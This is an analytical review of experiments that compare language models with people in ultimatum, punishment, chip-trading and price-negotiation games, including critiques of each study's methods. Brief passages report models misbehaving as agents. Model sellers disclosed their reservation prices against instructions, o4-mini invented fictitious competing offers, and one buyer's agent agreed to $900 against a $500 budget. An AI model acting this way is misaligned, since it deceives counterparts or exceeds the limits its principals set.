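
Models appear to punish unfairness much more in a game where somebody else gets the bad deal. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 people with GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. One player divided 30 points with another, who had to accept. The splits ranged from 15/15 to 20/10. An observer with 10 points then decided whether to give up a randomly set number of them, from 0 to 9, to wipe out the first player's earnings. Each person or simulated person made 60 of these decisions.

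All four models punished more often than people. The odds of punishing (the chance of punishing divided by the chance of not punishing) were about 12 times higher for o3-mini than for people and about 45 times higher for DeepSeek-R1. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished much more often as soon as the split went from 15/15 to 16/14, and their rate then stayed high. They were also less sensitive to the cost than people were, and GPT-3.5 punished more when the cost was higher. The two models trained to reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded more to cost than the other two and were closer to people overall.

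Each point was worth 0.01 yuan, so a person could lose at most 0.09 yuan in a round, but people still took the cost into account. A model loses nothing whatever the price, so it would be surprising if it treated 9 points exactly as a person does.

These results seem hard to square with Gemma's willingness to accept almost anything. In the Fehr-Schmidt model they would even be incompatible if they came from the same player. With three players, the model averages the discomfort over the other two. Suppose the split is 20/10 and punishment is free:

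- If the observer does nothing, she has 10 points, the same as the second player and 10 fewer than the first. She loses α × 10/2, or 5α.
- If she punishes, the first player has nothing and she is 10 points ahead of him. She loses β × 10/2, or 5β.

She punishes only if her alpha is larger than her beta. With Gemma's estimates, she would not punish even if punishing were free. The condition becomes stricter as the split gets fairer, and at 16/14 her alpha would have to be more than five thirds of her beta.

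But Gemma was not one of the four models, and nobody has shown both behaviors in a single model. The decisions also differ, because a responder who refuses 1 out of 10 is left with nothing, while an observer who pays 3 points to punish keeps the other 7. Liu and colleagues' prompts also put the model in the position of judging someone else's conduct. So the two results do not conflict, but they suggest that one alpha and one beta won't describe how models treat unfairness in general.

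The sudden jump at 16/14 also fits poorly with inequity aversion, which should produce a gradual increase. It looks more like the result of a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment. A model could follow that rule as an observer and still accept a small offer as a responder, because the text of the ultimatum game presents the responder's choice as one between some money and none. To test this, researchers would have to put the same model in both roles, with the same sums and cost of punishment.

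### Emotion ratings, moods and personas

Before each decision, Liu and colleagues asked people and models to rate how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, on scales from −100 to 100. In a second experiment without these questions, they found less punishment, so some of the punishment in the main experiment came from the questions. Asking for the ratings raised punishment more in GPT-3.5 and the two DeepSeek models than in people, and about as much in o3-mini as in people.

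Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that an intermediate emotional state affects the models' decisions. A simpler explanation is that the rating becomes part of the text the model continues, and a model that has just rated an allocation as very unpleasant will tend to produce a decision consistent with that rating. The experiment shows that the rating influences the decision, but this could happen without an intermediate emotional state.

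Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, induced moods in Qwen3-4B, another small model, either by describing an emotion in the prompt or by altering the model's internal activations in a direction associated with that emotion. The model refused more unfair ultimatum offers under sadness and disgust, and gave more as a dictator under sadness. Earlier experiments had found the same effects in people. Across the study's wider set of tasks, emotional prompts often produced extreme shifts, while altering the activations had smaller and less reliable effects that looked more like people's.

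Descriptions of a person's character also strongly affect a model's choices. Ferraz and colleagues gave each simulated player one of five levels of selfishness, from someone who puts fairness first to someone who ruthlessly pursues their own interests. Proposers then chose between an even split and keeping 80%. The share choosing the even split fell from 91% at the least selfish level to 17% at the most selfish. The researchers grouped human players by their answers to a questionnaire, and among them the share fell from 90% to 34%.

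The models' larger drop is not very surprising, because they were more or less told in the prompt which option to choose, while people who score high on a questionnaire have not been told to act selfishly. Changing the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 made little difference in most models.

The descriptions had no such steady effect on responders. The models accepted €8 out of €40 in 69% of cases at the least selfish level, 92% at the middle level and 75% at the most selfish. It is unclear how this compares with people, because Ferraz and colleagues write in some places that selfish people accept the low offer more often, and in others that they refuse it more often.

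Giving the model a name and gender had much less effect. When Corazzini and colleagues told Gemma that it was a man called Joseph or a woman called Kelly, its average offers stayed between 46% and 48% in every pairing, and its acceptance thresholds were about 1.5 for both personas.

Liu and colleagues gave each simulated player a much more detailed persona, based on one human participant's age, gender and five questionnaire scores. These personas made the models' punishment and emotion ratings more similar to people's. However, the studies give no general rule for how strong a persona description should be. If it specifies too much of the desired behaviour, the experiment mainly tests whether the model follows instructions.

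### The three tests

With Polachek and colleagues' data, we can compare the average and spread of the models' offers, and how the offers respond to the stakes, with those of people who read nearly the same ultimatum instructions. The spread below is the standard deviation of offers, which is approximate because it was calculated from the standard errors in their tables.

| | Average offer, up to 20,000 rupees | Spread at 20 rupees | Offers at 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 rupees |
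|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | 16 points | 24%, 17%, 14%, 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20% | 19 points | 23%, 37%, 8%, 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 5 points | 45%, 35%, 37%, 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 3 points | 39%, 40%, 40%, 30% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 2 points | 50%, 44%, 43%, 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 7 points | 6%, 3%, 4%, 3% |

Opus 4.5's average offer is very close to the human average, and its offers vary about as much as people's. Some of that variation comes from whether the prompt mentioned initial wealth, a difference people did not react to. Opus 4.5 also responded to the stakes nothing like people did. It offered 37% of 200 rupees but only 8% of 2,000, a drop that no theory of fairness or caution would predict.

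GPT-5 does better on the third test. Its offers fell by 8 points as the sum rose from 20 to 20,000 rupees, while people's fell by 12. Polachek and colleagues classify its response as irregular only because its offers rose again at 200,000 rupees, a sum that Andersen and colleagues never gave to people. Removing the veto lowered its offers by 11 points, close to the 12-point gap between the usual human averages in the two games. But GPT-5 offered more than twice as much as the villagers, and almost all of its offers were the same when the sum was 20 rupees.

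Sonnet 4.5's offers varied even less in some versions. It offered exactly 40% in all 300 replies when the stake was 200 rupees, and did the same when the stake was 2,000 rupees. If used to simulate a group of villagers, it would never produce the low offers that lead to most refusals.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers fell at every step up to 200,000 rupees, from 6% to zero.

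## People, language models and a calculating program in the same trading game

Players in the ultimatum game only decide how to split a fixed sum, while traders also affect the size of the surplus, which depends on which goods change hands and how many. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people, language models and a purpose-built program in the same trading game, with the same starting positions. Groups of people and groups of GPT-4o players produced about the same total surplus but made very different offers.

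### The chip game

Three players each start with ten chips of every colour in the game, which has versions with two, three and four colours. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. For every other colour, a computer picks each player's value at random between $0.10 and $1.00. Players know this range but not each other's values.

The three players take turns proposing to swap some chips of one colour for some of another. Each player gets three turns, so a game has nine proposals. The other two players accept or decline in private, and if both accept, one of them, picked at random, makes the trade. Everyone can see how many chips the others hold and what has happened so far, but the players can't talk. At the end, each earns the increase in the value of their chips, or nothing if the value has fallen.

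Suppose, using values from Qian and colleagues, that a blue chip is worth $0.20 to Ana and $0.90 to Ben. Ana gives Ben five blue chips for five green ones. She gives up chips worth $1.00 to her and receives chips worth $2.50, so she gains $1.50. Ben gives up chips worth $2.50 and receives chips worth $4.50 to him, so he gains $2.00, more than Ana even though they swapped equal numbers of chips. For equal gains, Ben would have to give 11 green chips for 10 blue ones, but he has only 10 green chips.

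The price affects how Ana and Ben split the surplus, but the total is $0.70 for every blue chip that moves. If Ana gives nine blue chips for five green ones, she gains $0.70 and Ben gains $5.60, for a total of $6.30. Swapping five for five would create $3.50. So a proposer who gives away most of the surplus can still be good for the group if enough chips change hands.

### The most a group could gain

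Qian and colleagues compared each group's total surplus with an upper bound. They calculated this bound by linear programming, which finds the largest possible total under a set of constraints. Here, the constraints were that no chips could appear or disappear and that nobody could end up worse off than they started.

Suppose Carl is the third player and values blue chips at $0.60. Ben values them most, so the group gains when he gets more of them. The group gains the most, $8.50, when Ben buys all ten of Ana's blue chips and five of Carl's. Ben has ten green chips, so to get these fifteen he has to give Ana four and Carl six, which is exactly what their blue chips were worth to them. Ben then gets the entire $8.50 and the others gain nothing. If the players only swapped chips one for one, Ben would trade his ten green chips for Ana's ten blue ones. The group would gain $7.00, or 82% of that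 maximum, with $3.00 going to Ana and $4.00 to Ben.

A group's percentage of the bound therefore doesn't measure how evenly its members shared the surplus, and in this example they could reach 100% only by sharing it as unevenly as possible. The calculation also uses everyone's true values, which the players don't know. No bargaining rules can guarantee every worthwhile trade when values are private, so a group can score below 100% without having played badly.

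### The players

The human players were 216 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They played in 72 groups of three, with 24 groups for each version of the game. Each group played twice, for a total of 144 games and 1,296 proposals. Participants received $4 plus their surplus from one of their two games, chosen at random, and earned $12.24 on average.

Qian and colleagues then replayed each human game with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, using the same chips and values. The researchers gave the models the rules and told them to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade that would lose money. In a second, "refined" setup, the model came up with three possible trades, then chose one in a separate step.

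The third kind of player was a program that Qian and colleagues call a Bayesian agent, because it revises probabilities based on what it observes. It starts by treating every possible value of the other players' chips as equally likely, and it assumes that the others accept any trade that leaves them better off. For each trade it could propose, it multiplies its own gain by the probability that at least one of the others will accept, then proposes the trade with the highest result.

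Suppose the program has Ben's value of $0.90 for a blue chip and moves first in the two-colour game. These are three of the offers it would consider for ten blue chips:

| Green chips offered | Chance that someone accepts | Gain if they do | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56% | $5.00 | $2.78 |
| 9 | 63% | $4.50 | $2.82 |
| 10 | 69% | $4.00 | $2.77 |

It offers nine. If both of the others decline, it rules out blue-chip values below $0.45 for each of them. If nothing else has changed by its next turn, it raises its price to ten green chips for eight blue ones.

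This program has a large advantage when it plays against copies of itself, because its assumption about the other players is then exactly right. In the first offer above, a responder who values blue chips at $0.44 would gain 10 cents while the proposer gained $4.50. The program assumes that the responder will accept. A person might refuse, although people mostly turn down small shares when they know how small they are, and here the responder can't see the proposer's gain.

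### Similar totals

These are the average percentages of the upper bound that the groups reached:

| | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| GPT-4o, refined | 68% | 64% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, refined | 45% | 43% | 33% |
| Bayesian agent | 74% | 80% | 73% |

At the start of a game, a player can propose about 37 trades that might benefit both sides if there are two colours, and about 251 if there are four. People and both models did worst with four colours, while the Bayesian agent did about as well with four as with two. The extra step in the refined setup made little difference, except in the four-colour game, where Gemini did worse with it.

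People and basic GPT-4o did not differ statistically significantly in any version of the game, but this does not show that they perform equally well. Going by the published standard errors, GPT-4o's true average in the three-colour game could plausibly be anywhere from 7 percentage points below people's to 13 points above it.

Qian and colleagues also report that, in the two-colour game, people did not differ significantly from either Gemini or the Bayesian agent. The Gemini result is odd because Gemini's average was 18 points below people's, about two and a half times the standard error of the difference. The tests may have compared dollar amounts instead of percentages of the bound, which could explain this. With three or four colours, people clearly did better than Gemini and worse than the Bayesian agent.

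### Different offers

The next table shows the average offer in the three-colour game. A ratio above 1 means the proposer offered more chips than they asked for.

| | Ratio, accepted offers | Ratio, refused offers | Proposer's gain, accepted offers | Proposer's potential gain, refused offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.04 | 0.84 | $1.21 | $1.83 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 0.92 | $0.44 | $0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.39 | 1.08 | $0.33 | $0.53 |
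| Bayesian agent | 0.94 | 0.78 | $3.17 | $3.39 |

The medians are much the same as the averages. In the median accepted offer, people swapped chips one for one, while GPT-4o gave 1.6 chips for every chip it received. The medians are a useful check because an average of ratios can be misleading. For example, a 2-for-1 offer and a 1-for-2 offer average 1.25 rather than 1.

As a proposer, GPT-4o gained about a third as much as people did from each accepted proposal. Its groups still created just as much surplus, because the other GPT-4o players accepted most proposals and received much of the surplus themselves. Each player was a responder on six of the nine turns, so it could earn as a responder what it gave away as a proposer. This works in a group where everyone is generous, but one generous player among tougher ones would not get back what it gave away.

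Qian and colleagues call the models' offers concessionary, and suggest that training on cooperative dialogue or an aversion to unequal outcomes might explain them. In the two-colour game, Gemini lost an average of 31 cents on its accepted proposals, and a median of 10 cents, despite an instruction not to propose losing trades. Part of the explanation for these offers is probably that Gemini miscalculated or failed to follow the instruction, so they are poor evidence that it preferred to be generous.

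### Regret

To judge individual decisions, Qian and colleagues looked at whether a player could have done better by waiting or choosing differently. They sorted decisions into three categories:

- No regret: no better opportunity came up later.
- Forced regret: a better opportunity came up, but the player's earlier decision made it impossible to take.
- Unforced regret: the player could have taken a better opportunity but didn't.

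They illustrate all three with one three-colour game. On turn 1, Player 3 accepted a trade that left them with too few chips to accept a better offer on turn 2. Their chips were worth $10.80 after the trade, and could have been worth $11.00 if they had waited. This was forced regret. On turn 7, Player 2 turned down a profitable trade and never made up for it, ending that stretch with $14.90 instead of $15.00, which was unforced regret. On turn 8, Player 2 made a proposal that raised the value of their chips to $15.30. No better trade came up afterwards, so they had nothing to regret. (The appendix numbers the last two turns 8 and 9.)

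The Bayesian agent made more no-regret proposals than people or the models, and fewer that it could regret. It also declined the most offers. It accepts any offer that leaves it better off, so it declined these because the other copies of the agent were asking for trades that would have cost it money, not because the split was unfair. People and the models accepted more trades that they could later regret. Forced regret was slightly more common among the models, which Qian and colleagues interpret as a sign of limited foresight.

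The categories rely on hindsight. Player 3 may have been right to take a sure gain on turn 1, since nobody could know that a better offer would follow. The amounts in the example are also only 10 to 40 cents, and a simple count weights a missed 10 cents the same as a missed $4.

The analysis leaves out decisions that would count against Gemini in particular. Qian and colleagues excluded losing trades because they didn't want to guess why a player would make one. But at least half of Gemini's accepted proposals in the two-colour game lost money, so the analysis of that game omits most of the model's worst proposals. They also excluded proposals that nobody accepted, because the proposer might have been sending a signal or might have misjudged demand. The regret categories therefore can't show whether people took sensible risks when they made offers that nobody accepted.

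### Fairness or counting

Qian and colleagues write that people made concessions "motivated by fairness norms". Their evidence is mainly that people proposed trades with balanced numbers of chips. As the trade between Ana and Ben shows, an equal number of chips doesn't mean equal gains. Players didn't know what the chips were worth to anyone else, so they couldn't equalise gains, and their trades can't be used to estimate an alpha or beta.

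The Bayesian agent is the best evidence that a ratio near one for one need not reflect fairness. Its only objective is its own money, but its accepted offers averaged 0.94 in the three-colour game and 0.97 in the four-colour game. Selfish traders end up near one for one because all the colours have similar values on average. The program differed from people in how much it gained, $3.17 per accepted proposal compared with their $1.21, because it was better at choosing which colours to trade and how many.

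Trading one-for-one is also an easy rule to follow. When Qian and colleagues tried two smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, about 90% of the offers were to swap one chip for another. They call this "lazy generation" and don't mention fairness. People made larger trades, of about ten chips in total, so they weren't doing quite the same thing. But if swapping equal numbers can be a lazy default for a model, it can be one for a person too.

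In the three- and four-colour games, the median human offer was one for one among both accepted and refused offers. If people shared a norm that one-for-one swaps are fair, responders should have been more willing to accept them. Responders may just have checked whether the trade would make them money, which the screen calculated for them. A purely selfish player refuses every losing trade in the chip game, whereas anyone who refuses a positive offer in the ultimatum game gives up money. It would be better evidence of fairness if people refused profitable trades because the terms seemed greedy.

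Players gave mixed accounts of their strategies. In an earlier version of the article, Qian and colleagues wrote that answers to a survey after the game "consistently emphasized fairness and cooperation". But in the published version, they counted the strategies people described, and only about a quarter of the responses were about collaborating (56, compared with 112 about maximising profit and 55 about collecting particular colours). Players also rated themselves near the middle of a ten-point scale from competitive to collaborative. These ratings are hard to interpret because the top of the scale is "Very aggressive" in the earlier version and "highly collaborative" in the published one.

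Two changes to the experiment would help separate fairness from habit. If green chips were worth $0.25 instead of $0.50, people who cared about value would ask for more green chips in exchange for other colours, while people following a habit would keep swapping equal numbers. Experimenters could also tell participants that the other two players are computer programs whose earnings go to nobody. Only people who had been trying to be fair would then ask for more.

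### What refused offers reveal about risk

Qian and colleagues also described people's behaviour as "risk-taking" in the abstract of the earlier version. In the published abstract, they instead wrote that people's proposals were more likely to be rejected, which is closer to what the experiment measured.

A refused offer is weak evidence that the proposer was willing to take risks. People's refused proposals would have earned them $1.83 on average, compared with $1.21 for the accepted ones, so they did sometimes give up a better chance of acceptance for a larger gain. But they may not have known it. Someone who wrongly thinks others value blue chips at $0.30 will make offers that seem safe but that nobody accepts. The experimenters didn't ask players how likely they thought each offer was to succeed, so we can't tell whether players were willing to take risks or misjudged what others would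 accept.

A player whose offer is refused also loses much less here than in the ultimatum game. They keep all their chips, can still accept other people's offers, and get another turn unless that was their last. Even a cautious person could therefore reasonably try an ambitious offer early on.

People look bold compared with GPT-4o and cautious compared with the Bayesian agent. They asked for more than GPT-4o but much less than the Bayesian agent, which is risk-neutral by design and made the offers most likely to fail. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), an experiment involving several of the same researchers, describes the same human players as making conservative trades and attributes part of their lost surplus to this. It also calls the one-for-one swaps a fairness norm. Researchers have therefore described people in the same 144 games as both risk-taking and conservative.

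GPT-4o's offers don't show a clear preference for safety either. A cautious proposer gives up some gain to make acceptance more likely, so its refused offers should be the ones in which it asked for more. In the three-colour game, GPT-4o's refused offers would have earned it less than its accepted ones, 35 cents compared with 44. However, the prompt instructed models to pass by asking for more chips than anyone could give, so some of the refused offers may have been passes.

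### Separate groups and newer models

People played only with people, and each model played only with copies of itself. The acceptance rates therefore reflect how a group's proposers and responders behave together, and we can't infer from them how mixed groups would do. People might accept GPT-4o's offers even more often, since they would collect the extra chips and perhaps give less in return. The Bayesian agent might do very well against GPT-4o, or badly against people who refuse to trade with it.

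GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both date from May 2024. Zhu and colleagues later wrote more elaborate prompts for a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was one of the two that had mostly swapped single chips. In simulated games among copies of itself, it reached 59.5% of the bound, far more than Gemini 1.5 Pro but slightly less than GPT-4o's average of about 62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than Flash, but took more than 40 seconds to respond. Different prompts were enough to change Flash's timid offers, so the smaller model was not inherently limited to them.

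Zhu and colleagues say that this is significantly better than people, who they report reached 53.7%. The size of the lead is uncertain. They attribute the human figure to all 72 of the original groups, but the three percentages that Qian and colleagues published for those groups average about 58%, which would leave a lead of about 2 points. Of those three percentages, only the 54% for the four-colour game matches the figure Zhu and colleagues give. Zhu and colleagues then let 243 new participants use the model's help, so the same games included offers from people and from the model.

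*Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the original participants' records to test how well newer models could simulate such players, rather than outperform them. One language model read the records of 144 participants and scored each person from 0 to 10 on traits taken from bargaining research, wherever it found direct evidence. A second model then played the game with those profiles in its prompt. Na and colleagues compared its results with 48 games played by different people under different conditions.

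Giving the model a profile with a single well-chosen trait brought the simulated results closer to the human ones than giving it no profile or a general-purpose persona. Adding more traits brought no clear benefit, and some traits made the simulation worse than having no profile at all. Profiles based on people's behaviour in other kinds of games were less useful than those based on bargaining. The comparison used whole distributions of results, so a good match doesn't mean that the model could predict what a particular person would do. It also doesn't explain why the people in the records traded as they did, because, as Na and colleagues point out, someone who declines an offer may be distrustful, concerned about fairness or averse to risk.

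## Price negotiation over several rounds

In the ultimatum game, a proposer who asks for too much loses the deal, but a seller who does so in a negotiation with several rounds usually gets a lower bid in reply and can still come down. A model that makes a bold opening offer may therefore still end up with a poor price by conceding too fast, revealing its limit or accepting too soon.

### Opening offers

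*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four small OpenAI models negotiated the price of a house. The asking price was $240,000, and both sides saw the same description of the house and of recent sales nearby. The seller's reservation price was $225,000 and the buyer's was $235,000, and each side knew only its own. The human results came from an earlier experiment by Mourad Heddaya and colleagues. Each model played both sides of 100 negotiations.

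These are the medians when the two sides could write freely to each other:

| | Buyer's "anchor" | Seller's "anchor" | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,500 | $229,500 | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $225,000 | $227,500 | $228,500 |
| o4-mini | $225,000 | $226,500 | $226,300 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | $228,000 | $225,000 |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | $227,000 | $225,000 |

The prices hardly changed when the two sides could exchange only numbers.

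Shah and colleagues conclude that people open near the midpoint of the bargaining range, while model buyers open at the seller's floor. The claim about people is doubtful because the paper defines a player's anchor inconsistently, as the first offer in one place and as the centre of a curve fitted to all of the player's offers in another. If the human figures in the table were first offers, the typical buyer would have opened $1,000 above the typical seller's opening price, leaving them nothing to negotiate. The figures are more likely to be the centres of curves, which are weak evidence of where people began.

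The model buyers' figure is easier to interpret for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, because their final price was also $225,000. The buyer apparently stayed near that figure throughout. It is the best price in the range for a buyer, who takes the entire $10,000 surplus, yet Shah and colleagues call this a failure to "assert value or infer strategic room". The seller, which was the same model, gave up the whole surplus.

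An opening bid of $225,000, the seller's floor, doesn't show that the buyer had worked out the seller's limit. The buyer may have chosen it as a round number about 6% below the asking price. The seller may also have disclosed it, since sellers from three of the four models often revealed their reservation price early, against their instructions. The bid isn't very aggressive either, because a buyer who expects to split the difference with a $240,000 asking price has to open at $220,000 to settle at the midpoint, $230,000.

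Shah and colleagues then wrote six versions of the prompt that gave one or both sides better or worse alternatives and more or less time. GPT-4o mini's median price was $225,000 in all six, and GPT-4.1 nano's was $235,000 in five, whichever side had the advantage. Removing the description of the house and its neighbours had a larger effect, moving GPT-4.1 mini's price from between $230,000 and $233,800 to $225,000 in every version.

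The models seem to have settled on one end of the price range for some reason other than fairness or fear of losing the deal. Two fair players would agree on a price near the middle, and a seller worried about losing the deal would lower its price further when its alternatives were poor.

A high opening price can work very well if the model is good at making concessions afterwards. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, most of them at Yale, tested DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, o3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5. The models bargained over 600 products in every combination of buyer and seller, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The seller posted a price, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds to bargain.

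The most successful model opened far above its cost and came down over several rounds. It had the largest share of the surplus and the highest rate of deals, although one might expect a tough seller to lose some sales. But every model's prompt included advice to open aggressively and pace concessions, so the result shows that some models follow this advice better than others, not that they would bargain this way without it.

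### The pace of concession

Bergemann and colleagues measure a concession as a fraction of the gap between a player's current offer and its reservation price. Suppose Ana won't sell her bicycle for less than $120 and asks for $220. If she lowers her price to $190, she has given up $30 of the $100 she could concede, or 30%. Another 30% concession, this time from the remaining $70, would bring her price to $169.

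Buyers that conceded quickly got the smallest share of the surplus and made the fewest deals. The second result is surprising because concessions should make agreement easier. Bergemann and colleagues argue that a buyer that raises its bids quickly and evenly shows the seller how much it is willing to pay. The seller then has a reason to wait, and the buyer may reach its limit before the seller has lowered its price enough. The evidence comes from only five models, which differ in many other ways, so the link between conceding quickly and doing worse remains a correlation.

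*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed some of that uncertainty by having 13 models bargain against the same program instead of each other. The program followed known rules and had a hidden reservation price, a degree of urgency and a temperament. The researchers also entered three simple bargainers, which conceded 1%, 10% or 30% of their remaining distance with each offer. These earned 27%, 29% and 39% of the surplus, respectively, so conceding most slowly was the worst of the three policies against this opponent.

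All the language models except GPT-4o mini did better than the simple bargainers. Some models opened with tough offers and held their position, some opened with tough offers and then conceded, and others moved toward the middle. Each model kept the same style against all six variants of the program.

Shah and colleagues describe the timing of concessions with an S-shaped curve fitted to each player's offers:

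*y* = *d* + *b* × tanh(*ax* − *c*)

Here *y* is the offer on turn *x*. The parameter *b* is half the total distance the player moves, *a* is how suddenly the player moves, *c* shifts the movement earlier or later, and *d* is the centre of the curve. "Burstiness" is the size of *a* multiplied by *b*, after rescaling both to lie between 0 and 1, so it is high for a player who makes a large move all at once. The rigidity index is:

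1 − 1.32 / (|*a*| × number of turns)

1.32/|*a*| is the length of the steepest stretch of the curve, where the player makes about 58% of the total movement. Human sellers scored 0.72 in negotiations that averaged 5.6 turns, so they made most of their concessions in about a turn and a half. GPT-4.1 mini's buyers scored 0.008, which should mean that they conceded at an even pace throughout.

Shah and colleagues take that low score as a sign of over-compliance, but these buyers opened and closed at $225,000. A nearly flat line gets a low score whether the player concedes steadily or hardly moves, so a low score alone doesn't show over-compliance. The curve also has four parameters, and each player made only a handful of offers. For both reasons, the prices are much better evidence than these scores.

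Models, too, can be slow to agree. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew the likely demand for the product. Perfectly calculating players would have needed 1.25 rounds on average, while the models took 2.98. The surplus shrank with every round under the rules, so the delay destroyed 21% to 34% of what the two sides could have earned. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, not an estimate of what waiting would cost a firm, because programs can exchange offers in seconds.

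The most capable models took longer than the weakest (3.25 rounds compared with 2.75), but they found better contracts. Before any loss from delay, their contracts were worth 98.9% of the possible surplus, compared with 91.0% for the weakest models.

### Disclosure

A bargainer who learns the other side's reservation price can use it to find a fair price or to demand nearly everything. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, to see which they would do. The prompts told the models to maximise their own gains, and each model mostly played against a copy of itself.

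In one experiment, a buyer and a seller negotiated the price of a single item. They knew either exactly what the item was worth to each side or only whether a profitable deal existed. The researchers scored the results with a rescaled Nash product, which is 1 for an even split, 0.36 for a 90/10 split and 0 for no deal.

When GPT-5.1 had four messages to reach a deal, the exact figures raised its agreement rate from 70% to 93%, but the average score of its agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24. If all the deals had been alike, the split would have changed from about 70/30 to about 94/6.

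When the negotiation is limited to two messages, it is an ultimatum game. As the seller, GPT-5.1 took 97% of the surplus when it made the offer and less than 1% when it received one. These results are close to what backward induction predicts and far from the average human offer of 40%. GPT-5, an earlier model from the same company, offered 45% in Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum game, though with different instructions.

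Longer talks usually brought the two sides closer together. When the limit rose from two messages to six, the average score of agreements with full information rose from 0.24 to 0.92 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.06 to 0.83 for GPT-6 Sol. Grok 4.7 remained an exception, averaging 0.17 at six messages. With failed negotiations counted as zero, seven of the ten models scored higher at six messages when they had the exact figures than when they did not. So disclosure led some models to bargain much more greedily, but it did not generally make bargaining worse.

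Knowing the other side's limits did the most damage in auctions, where three buyers and three sellers each named one price and could not revise it. Suppose Ana would sell for $120 and Ben would pay $200. If they know little about each other, she might ask for $140 and he might bid $180, and they trade. If they know each other's limits, she might ask for $180 because he can afford it, and he might bid $140 because she would accept it, so they miss a deal that would have left them $80 better off in total.

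All ten models asked for more as sellers when they knew everyone's exact values than when they knew only how the traders ranked. With exact values, the share of the possible gains that traders realised fell from 97% to 62% for Grok 4.7 and from 95% to 64% for Opus 5.5. These losses arose because both sides tried to claim the same gains and could not try again if they failed to agree. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem can't explain them, because it concerns traders with private values, and here everyone's values were known.

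When two models swapped goods instead, having exact values helped some models and hurt others. GPT-6 Sol's total gains fell from 98% to 91% of the maximum, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 72% to 86%. Erdogan and colleagues found that with full information, several models made more counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total. With ten kinds of goods to trade, good swaps were harder to find, and nine of the ten models did better with exact values.

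Bargainers also reveal information through their tone. In *TERMS-Bench*, a separate language model put the program's offers into words. In some variants the wording reflected the program's temperament, but it never affected the prices. Every model earned 1 to 6 percentage points less in these variants, even though the added information should have helped. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models concede too much to a warm message and react badly to a pushy one. In a version with real products and price histories, the loss was smaller for all eleven models that played it, perhaps because they had more reliable information than tone.

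Bargainers may also give false information. In the house sale, o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7% of negotiations, compared with 3% for people.

### Closing

In a 2021 experiment by Andrew Davis and Kyle Hyndman, people bargained as suppliers and retailers over a wholesale price and an order quantity, without knowing how much customers would buy. Kirshner, Pan and Wu repeated the experiment with language models in *Talking terms*. The models generally bargained like people, using simple rules, but were more inclined to agree. The supply chain as a whole did better as a result, though suppliers and retailers may have split the profit less equally.

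A summary of the study, *AI exhibits human-like bargaining behavior* (Kirshner, Pan and colleagues, 2026), attributes this to a "myopic view that any agreement is better than no agreement". That view is correct in the last round for a player who cares only about money, as long as the deal is profitable, but it is a mistake in earlier rounds, when refusing might bring a better offer.

The researchers also found that a supplier could do better if its model was told that the supplier's costs were higher than they really were. This makes sense if the model agrees to deals too readily, because an overstated cost raises the lowest price it will accept. The supplier's gain reduced both the retailers' profits and the total profit.

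A tendency to reach agreement is more harmful when it leads a model to accept a loss. Liang and Xu's models reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but one side lost money on the contract in 19.2% of negotiations among the weakest group of models, 0.6% among the middle group and none among the most capable. In *TERMS-Bench*, 600 of each model's 1,800 negotiations had no price that suited both sides. Twelve of the 13 models never agreed to a deal in these cases, and the other did so about once.

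Those models had a firm reservation price in their instructions, and models may be less likely to stay within a vaguer limit. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the buyer's agent agreed to pay $900.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament that is the largest study of what helps an agent close a deal. Participants wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o mini, so any differences came from the prompts. The agents bargained over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair. According to Liang and Xu, the published version covers 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers. The results below come from the 2025 version, which covers about 120,000 negotiations.

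Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each prompt for warmth, meaning how much it emphasised friendliness and empathy. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals and left their counterparts more satisfied. They also earned more overall in the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on different issues. When they reached a deal, however, warm agents claimed less of the value, while dominant agents claimed more.

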